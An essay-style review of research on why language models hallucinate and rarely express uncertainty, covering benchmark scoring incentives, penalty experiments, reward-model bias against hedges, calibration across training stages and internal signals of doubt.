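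The arithmetic is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker. It explains how models behave only if developers choose training data, methods and finished models based on test scores, and so end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues assert that this happens but do not measure it.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive to guess and its limits. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%, so it ranks below o4-mini when only accuracy counts.

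When prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible. Yet OpenAI released the model with a default tendency to abstain that lowered its accuracy on this test by nearly six points. Accuracy scores may push developers towards building models that guess, but they evidently don't determine every decision developers make.

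### Which benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common the incentive to guess is. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

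This sample of ten tests is small and dates from mid-2025, and the researchers who selected it had a thesis to support. Abstention is a natural response in some of the tests but matters less in others, such as one that checks whether a model can follow instructions like avoiding commas. Still, the sample covers tests that developers report when they release models.

Even when a benchmark reports better measures, accuracy may still get the most attention. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, with separate grades for correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. They wrote that an ideal model would not attempt questions it wasn't confident about, but developers often quote only a model's accuracy on the benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also reports the share of questions a model leaves unanswered and its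 accuracy on those it attempts, but keeps overall accuracy as the primary metric for short factual questions. The paper acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy for that metric.

### An experiment with stated and unstated penalties

The *Nature* article reports an experiment that the preprint lacked. Kalai and colleagues tested which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. With this method, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

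The table shows average scores without the check and then with it. A penalty of 1 means that each wrong answer cost a point.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
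| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5 with the rule unstated, the scores imply that the check reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed two-thirds of the errors. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score, with and without a penalty.

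In the "rule stated, no penalty" column, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. GPT-5's rise from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore doesn't measure the value of abstaining. The check also raised every score when errors carried a penalty of 1 that the prompt didn't mention, so the penalty alone was enough to favour the check. Stating the rule lets the same model guess on one test and abstain on another.

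With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Judging from the scores, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt stated no rule, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1%. Both models' developers worked under the same public benchmarks, so scoring alone can't explain how often a model guesses.

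### Whether models act on a stated penalty

An open rubric is useful only if models adjust their behaviour to it. Kalai and colleagues found that the four models they tested abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Other tests have been less encouraging.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from about 9% to 99%. The models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, barely changed how often they abstained. Telling the models to base this decision on their own confidence made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's normalised score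 from −0.54 to −0.09. That was still below the zero it would have scored by always abstaining, because its stated confidence was too high.

Models may also abstain more because of the prompt's wording rather than the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

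Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it. The threshold still had almost no effect. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. They had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, so their size could partly explain why the results differ from those of the *Nature* experiment.

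In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, a somewhat larger open model, did abstain more often as the instructed threshold rose, and also as its own confidence fell. With no threshold in the prompt, it tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. A model that had perfectly learned to maximise accuracy would always answer, however low its confidence.

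Training mostly on tasks without penalties gives a model little incentive to learn how to use one, so a weak response to a stated penalty doesn't refute the claim that scoring encourages guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) supports the role of incentives more directly. In that study, leading models largely ignored penalties stated in the prompt, but models trained with an actual penalty for wrong answers abstained more when the penalty was larger. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to several, which is a problem for open rubrics because they require one model to handle different penalties.

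Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold. A nurse asking about two drugs, for example, won't add that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. An assistant would have to infer the stakes from the question, and a test that states them can't measure that ability.

### An objection from the design of the models

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation and argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer learns which pieces of text tend to occur together and has no access to the world those texts describe. On a topic with little training text, it produces a plausible continuation. They say it must always produce a continuation, so it can't choose between guessing and holding back, and rewards can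 change only the style of what it generates.

The last step is wrong, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Training can make it more or less likely, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate part of this reply, saying that a learned abstention is just another pattern of text and has no connection to whether the model has the answer. But GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, so it must have some usable, if imperfect, signal of whether it has the answer.

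Their experimental evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and makes the model abstain if one fails. They report that it blocked every false answer. This shows that a reliable database can catch errors in the areas it covers, but leaves open whether training can reduce them.

The preprint had already answered the broader claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions, did simple arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger argument when they say that incentives don't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood should still answer under a 90% confidence threshold, and if it repeats the falsehood every time, the two-answer check won't detect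 the error.

### Hedged answers score the same as plain ones

The scoring argument explains why models seldom say "I don't know". It is much less successful at explaining why they seldom say "I think".

SimpleQA's grading instructions, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces, allow hedging in a correct answer as long as the answer is complete and contains nothing false or contradictory. A wrong answer counts as wrong even if it begins with "I'm not sure, but". For a model that is 60% sure, the expected scores are therefore:

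| Reply | Plain accuracy | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Nouakchott." | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure." | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 |

A hedge changes nothing in either column, so a grader like this neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. But some ways of expressing doubt can lose points. Under these instructions, "1961, or possibly 1962" would probably count as wrong if the true year were 1961, because it includes a false alternative.

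Open rubrics with these three grades wouldn't encourage hedging either. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% sure should abstain. For the nurse, "I think they're safe together, but check with a pharmacist" might be more useful than "I don't know", yet it would lose as many points as a plain "yes" if the drugs turned out to be dangerous.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They describe their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining answers as deliberately simple, and say that tests should eventually cover phrases such as "I would guess". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, calls for partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. The paper's scoring formulas give such credit only for abstaining.

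Training that discourages "I don't know" could also make hedges rarer, if models learn a generally confident style from it. None of these studies tested that. A more direct explanation is that the people who rate replies during post-training dislike hedges, so their ratings would penalise "I think" even when the answer is correct.

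## Comparing models before and after each stage of training

If raters' dislike of hedges explains why models seldom express doubt, hedges should be present in pretrained models' answers and become rarer during preference training. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved before and after each stage. Training could remove the words that express doubt, and it could also remove the differences in confidence between answers that those words would convey.

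### A model trained only to predict text

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. It had 318 million parameters, and they trained it on 1.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Classical Chinese, the literary language that writers in China used until the early 20th century. Classical Chinese has many set phrases for not knowing something, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

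The researchers first tested whether the model reacted differently to real and invented history. They used *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of ln p(token))

Here p(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. A model that assigned every token a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely options for each token.

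The prompts came in three groups of 92. The first described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as the general Li Jing being sent to conquer the Arab Empire. The third gave real events a fictional turn. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying. The model's average perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones (2.39 times as high) and 132.8 for mixed ones.

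The model expressed doubt less often when answering unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. When asked what the internet was, the model wrote about manufacturing quotas in the style of a Qing dynasty official. The researchers attribute the difference to the old texts, in which ministers often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of courtesy and then answer in detail. In their account, the model copies this formula when a question resembles those exchanges.

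Chen and colleagues call the difference between 8.3% and 3.5% suggestive rather than definitive. It is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the seven checkpoints compared in the test came from one training run, so they aren't independent. A safer finding is that doubt phrases didn't become more common on unfamiliar questions as training went on. Their rate varied between about 2% and 8%, while the perplexity ratio rose from 1.21 to 1.50 on a small set of prompts.

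They repeated the tests on seven other models without post-training: four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, with 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters. All but the two smallest Japanese models had higher perplexity on invented history. None of the seven used significantly more doubt phrases on unfamiliar questions. The English models used them in about 4% of answers to either kind of question, and the Japanese models in less than 1%. GPT-2 XL, the largest, completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". These checks were small, with 20 unfamiliar questions in English and five in Japanese, so they could have missed a modest effect. GPT-2 XL used doubt phrases more often on unfamiliar questions (4.7% against 2.7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

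Some of the perplexity gap may also reflect familiar wording rather than knowledge, because the phrase about Huo Qubing marching from Longxi occurs 40 times in the training text, while the phrase about a campaign against the Arabs never occurs. Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" requires an explicit training signal such as RLHF, but they tested no post-trained model and none larger than GPT-2 XL.

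Their results do suggest that small pretrained models learn when writers hedge rather than when the models themselves lack an answer. Ulmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial assistants. The epistemic markers most common in public text collections also tended to be most common in the assistants' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers couldn't confirm that the assistants had trained on those texts.

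### Hedges before and after preference training

To find where in training overconfidence begins, Zhou and colleagues took the prompts they had used to count markers and ran them on earlier versions of the same model families. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models davinci (pretrained only), text-davinci-002 (after supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (after RLHF). They also compared Meta's pretrained LLaMA-2 models with the LLaMA-2 chat models.

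The pretrained and supervised versions used more hedges than strengtheners, but the order reversed after RLHF. This fits the view that preference training makes models sound more certain, but only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from supervised fine-tuning, because the LLaMA-2 chat models had both kinds of training. The result is also about the balance between hedges and strengtheners, so it doesn't show that preference training made plain statements more common, although they were by far the most common kind of answer in ordinary use.

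The researchers then looked for a cause in a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score 183 combinations of question and reply, using questions such as "What is the capital of X?" The average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges. Training a language model to earn high scores from this reward model would therefore push it towards plain statements and away from hedges.

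Finally, they examined four public sets of preference data used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Raters therefore had a mild preference for text with neither hedges nor strengtheners, and they favoured hedged text least.

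### From a small bias in ratings to a large one in rewards

The bias in the ratings is far smaller than the bias in the reward model. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply a rater will choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The average gap between plain statements and hedges was 5.89 points. Taken literally, this gap predicts that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time, but their actual preference was much weaker. If hedges appear in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 points. The direct comparisons imply a gap of no more than about 0.2 points.

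One possible explanation is that hedges often occur in replies that are worse for other reasons, since writers who don't know the answer tend to hedge and to be vague or wrong. A reward model could then learn to give lower scores to replies containing "I'm not sure", even if raters had nothing against the phrase itself. When the model scores a complete reply, the quality of the answer could outweigh the effect of the phrase.

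Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model only the openings of replies, such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. The model could score only the marker, and its training data probably included few such fragments. The test therefore shows the direction of the bias much more reliably than its size. A better test would use complete answers that differ only in the hedge. To show that the ratings caused the bias, researchers would also need to balance the hedges in the preference data and retrain the reward model.

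A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect on the language model trained with it. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and a weight called β (beta) sets its strength. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If β is 0.05 and hedged replies score 0.12 points lower than plain ones, this would make hedged replies about 11 times less likely relative to plain ones. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the calculation shows only that a mild dislike of hedges among raters can be enough to make the trained model avoid them.

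The evidence has another gap, because the finished models came from OpenAI and Meta, while the reward model and preference data were public ones that others had built. Raters at those companies may have had similar tastes to the raters behind the public data, but the study doesn't test this.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test using confidence scores instead of hedges. They made two copies of each complete reply, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the reply. Quality can't explain the difference, because the two copies were otherwise identical.

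They also compared two pairs of open models before and after preference training. One pair used PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Their scores varied before preference training and were mostly high after it.

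Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO raised ECE, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered it in 9 of 12 comparisons.

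Calibration seems to have improved because the models became more accurate while their stated confidence had little room to rise. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that its average stated confidence was about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after. The model's confidence scores became better calibrated but no more informative, since almost every answer had the same score.

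Two further versions of Llama 3 provide stronger evidence that the reward model is responsible. Both learned from the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One used the ordinary reward model, and the other used one retrained to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. On the common-sense questions, ECE was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the retrained one, and accuracy was almost the same. Because only the reward model differed, this comparison supports a causal claim that before-and-after comparisons can't. The result applies to confidence scores given on request, so the same experiment with spontaneous hedges would be more useful here.

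### Confidence measured from repeated answers

Preference training can also change the confidence that researchers calculate from a model's probabilities rather than from a rating the model gives. In the best-known early example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated and that post-training made them less so. Those were probabilities of single letters, such as A or B, so the result is only weak evidence about free-text answers.

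Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open questions. They asked the model each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, confidence is 70%. They then checked whether the most common answer was right as often as this confidence implied.

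The researchers ran more than 650 tests, using trivia and mathematics questions, on several families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were not, and these were usually overconfident. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO.

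Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining: if a model's confidence were consistently too high, a simple adjustment would improve its predictions, so training should already have made it. For free-text answers, this argument works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Supervised fine-tuning scores predictions in the same way as pretraining, so calibration can survive it. Preference training rewards replies that raters like and does not similarly reward accurate probabilities. There is a mathematical proof that a miscalibrated model can be improved, but the claim that training will find the improvement is an assumption, which the experiments support.

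Pretrained models therefore have a usable signal of uncertainty that their wording doesn't reflect. In Chen and colleagues' small models, phrases expressing doubt didn't track perplexity, and in Nakkiran and colleagues' much larger models, the spread of repeated answers matched the error rate. After preference training, the signal may be weaker. A model that once gave three different dates for an event may now give the same wrong date every time. This could raise its faithfulness score, because an unhedged statement matches an answer that never varies, so a higher score after post-training doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved.

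### Each stage of an open model

Developers of some open models now publish a checkpoint from every stage, which allows finer comparisons. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints of Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

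| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors rose nearly 14-fold, from 63 to 852. Much of that rise came from a general increase in confidence, since confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled. The last column is a fairer measure of the harm. At most about 5% of answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more should be wrong. The pretrained model met that standard, and each later version missed it by a wider margin than the one before.

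The errors began to rise before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, a larger relative increase than any later stage caused. This partly conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' result for Mistral, where the supervised version stayed fairly well calibrated. Both results could be right, since the two studies measured confidence differently and the developers used different training data. Together, they make it hard to attribute the errors to preference training alone.

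Some figures in *The Alignment Paradox* conflict. Four pairs of pretrained and post-trained models appear in two sets of results. Accuracy falls after post-training for all four pairs in the first set, but rises for all four in the second, which breaks accuracy down by question set. Mistral 7B, for example, drops from 52% to 42% in the first but rises from 29% to 38% and from 45% to 60% on the two question sets in the second. The paper also reports that agreement among repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones, and the latter is far below the usual range for such methods. Confident errors increase after post-training in all of the paper's comparisons, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact multiples.

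Other recent work on open models is less informative about training stages. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) includes four preference-trained models chosen for their notably poor calibration, among them Tülu and OLMo 2, another model with published checkpoints. Because the models were chosen this way, they can't show how common poor calibration is.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open pretrained models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training can make a model's judgements better or worse, depending on the task. Post-training made the models worse on average at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, this change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. But post-training made models better at judging whether negated statements were true, which several of the pretrained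 models had got wrong. Neither task involved hedging.

In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, where it tended to rate the wrong texts as AI-written. A small amount of data can evidently change how a model answers a whole class of questions, including in ways the developer didn't intend. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't directly show, that a small bias in training data could affect hedging.

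### Training on checkable answers

Developers train many recent models to reason by rewarding final answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Ordinary rewards of this kind, like benchmarks that score only accuracy, give no credit for expressing doubt.

In Tülu 3, training on questions with checkable answers increased confident errors by 37%, from 621 in the DPO version to 852. Confident correct answers increased by more. Errors made up about a quarter of the net increase in confident answers, compared with about one in eight of the DPO version's confident answers. The answers were only about three tokens long, so the results are weak evidence about models that write pages of reasoning first.

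Written reasoning can affect calibration even without special training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics when prompts asked them to reason step by step. The most common answer to a school problem was nearly always right, but many individual attempts reached a different answer. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder ones. The researchers had predicted that step-by-step reasoning would lead to poor calibration, because a model can't foresee which answer it will reach before it works through the problem.

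These results concern token probabilities and agreement among answers. They don't show whether reasoning training makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, or makes its answers include "I'm not sure" more often. An answer could mention an unresolved step in the model's reasoning, or it could present a wrong conclusion from a long argument without a caveat.

### Changes of data and method

Comparisons between stages can show when a model changed, but usually not why, because developers change the data and the method at the same time. A supervised model may sound more certain simply because the example replies do. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public sets of supervised training data. All but the Tülu 3 data had more strengtheners than hedges, although the balance is uncertain because many of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. Confident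 errors still increased fourfold at the supervised stage of Tülu 3, so hedges in the example replies evidently don't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train the same pretrained model several times. They could keep the training method fixed and vary how often the example replies hedge, or keep the replies fixed and switch from supervised training to DPO. Leng and colleagues' comparison of two reward models comes closest to this, but it covers only stated confidence scores in small models.

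The same limits make it risky to generalise from 2023 models to current assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the pretrained versions of their leading models or the preference data, so outside researchers can test only the finished products and can't check how preference training changed their hedging. Post-training can also teach a model to express more doubt. GPT-5-mini, for example, is a finished assistant, and it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions by default. Whether preference training adds or removes hedges depends on which replies the developer rewards.

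## What models register internally and what they say

Training can teach a model to hedge its doubtful answers only if something inside the model distinguishes them from its other answers. Kidd and Birhane claimed that models have no such internal signal. Researchers have tested that claim by measuring the probabilities a model assigns to words, how closely its answers to a repeated question agree, and the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

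### Three measurements of doubt

Word probabilities are the easiest measure of a model's confidence to obtain. On a multiple-choice question, the measure is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter. Free text is harder, because "Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott" make the same claim but divide the probability among them. A low probability may mean only that the model had many ways to phrase its answer.

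*Semantic entropy* gets around this by grouping repeated answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Instead of using only the largest group, it measures how the answers are spread over all of them:

semantic entropy = −(the sum of p × ln p over the groups)

Here p is the share of answers in a group. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Mauritania and answers Nouakchott six times, Nouadhibou three times and Dakar once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten different answers give the maximum of ln 10, about 2.30. Ten matching answers give 0, even if they are all "Nouadhibou", which is wrong, or all "I don't know".

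The third method uses the model's *activations*, the thousands of internal numbers that each layer produces for every token. Researchers collect the activations from many answers that they have marked right or wrong, then train a *probe*, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict which answers are right. A trained probe needs only one answer instead of ten, but it may detect something that only correlates with correctness, such as how well known the subject is.

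Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions and found that uncertainty the models put into words was less well calibrated than uncertainty measured in other ways. Word probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, then hedges, and finally stated percentages, which clustered on multiples of five. Asking for hedges also seems to have made the word probabilities less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt included examples of hedged answers. On free-text questions, word probabilities had a slightly higher error (0.54) than hedges (0.49).

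Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made word probabilities and repeated answers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but less well calibrated. This counts against the AUROC of 0.51 that Huang and colleagues reported for post-trained models, which would mean that post-training had removed the signal that separates right from wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Terranova and colleagues used multiple-choice questions.

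### Varying answers, unvarying wording

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested whether three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worded their answers less confidently when their repeated answers disagreed. With an ordinary prompt, none of the five expressed any uncertainty. Yet on PopQA even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 in confidence, meaning that roughly one in five of its repeated answers contradicted the first. A model that never hedges should score about 0.5 on faithfulness (cMFG), and these models scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

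Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same model scored only 0.59 on Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 and cut Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and left unstable answers unhedged.

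The ordinary prompt asked for a succinct answer of at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging. But that instruction can't explain the misplaced hedges, which came from prompts that asked for hedging. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe the same mismatch in later work, including in strong models, and train models to hedge more faithfully.

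Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this in more detail in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They sampled several answers to each question, calculated the semantic entropy, and had another language model rate how much doubt each answer expressed. The table gives the correlation between semantic entropy and expressed doubt on three sets of short factual questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that expressed doubt rises exactly in step with the spread of answers.

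| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Some of the low PopQA correlations exaggerate the problem. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt but has a semantic entropy near 0, which lowers the correlation even though the reply is sensible. Llama 3.1 8B declined 43% of the PopQA questions and Qwen2.5 declined 37%. Mistral declined only 15%, so refusals are a weaker explanation for its correlation of 0.15.

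Ji and colleagues also note that the models rarely hedged their answers and mostly either answered plainly or declined. The correlations therefore mainly show whether a model declines when its answers vary, and provide little evidence of whether it can choose between "probably" and "possibly".

### A direction for doubtful wording

Ji and colleagues then looked for the source of the doubtful wording in the activations of the three smaller models. For each layer, they took the average activations for questions that a model answered with a lot of expressed doubt and subtracted the average for questions it answered with little. After scaling to length 1, the difference is a direction, r, along which the two kinds of question lie apart. To test whether the direction affects the output, they changed the activations h while the model was generating:

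new h = h + α × r

A positive α made the answers sound more doubtful and a negative α made them sound more certain, with larger effects for values further from zero. Qwen2.5 responded much less than the other two models. A direction calculated from TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets, so it doesn't depend on the particular questions used to calculate it.

These models evidently have an internal variable that controls how doubtful an answer sounds, but it is only loosely related to how much the answers vary. The table suggests that this control works but is set wrongly.

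Probes can also predict the spread of answers before the model generates anything. Ji and colleagues trained one probe to predict semantic entropy and another to predict expressed doubt, using activations from the last token of the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two probes' predictions together separated hallucinations from other responses with an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA. Measuring both quantities from sampled answers instead gave 0.80, 0.66 and 0.76. Because refusals count as non-hallucinations here, part of this success comes from predicting refusals, which is easier than recognising a false answer.

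Kidd and Birhane's claim that models have no representation of uncertainty is therefore wrong for the models researchers have examined since. It is harder to tell whether the representation is good enough to act on.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism that may explain some false answers given without any statement of uncertainty. They broke the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, into *features*, patterns that each respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how these influence one another. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards declining. Features for familiar people and topics suppress that group. For example, the model answers basketball when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an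 unfamiliar name.

To check this account, the researchers switched on the features for a known answer during the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded as if it were unsure.

The mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the particular fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

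This evidence is detailed, but it covers only a few examples in one model. The interventions had to be strong, and some had unexpected results. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names, for example, didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The mechanism also controls whether the model declines to answer, not whether it hedges. Still, the evidence suggests why the clinic's assistant might answer so readily. Both drugs have familiar names, which could be enough to suppress a refusal even if the model has learned little about combining them.

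### What it costs to remove errors

In 2026 Yona and colleagues argued that signals of doubt in the usual AUROC range, 0.70 to 0.85, are too weak to remove most errors without an unacceptable tradeoff. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies.

They simulated a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has well-calibrated confidence. The model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a cut-off, which is raised until only 5% of its responses are errors. At an AUROC of 0.71, this discards 52% of the correct answers, or 390 out of 750. The loss is about 28% at 0.85 and falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. They know of no method that reaches that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

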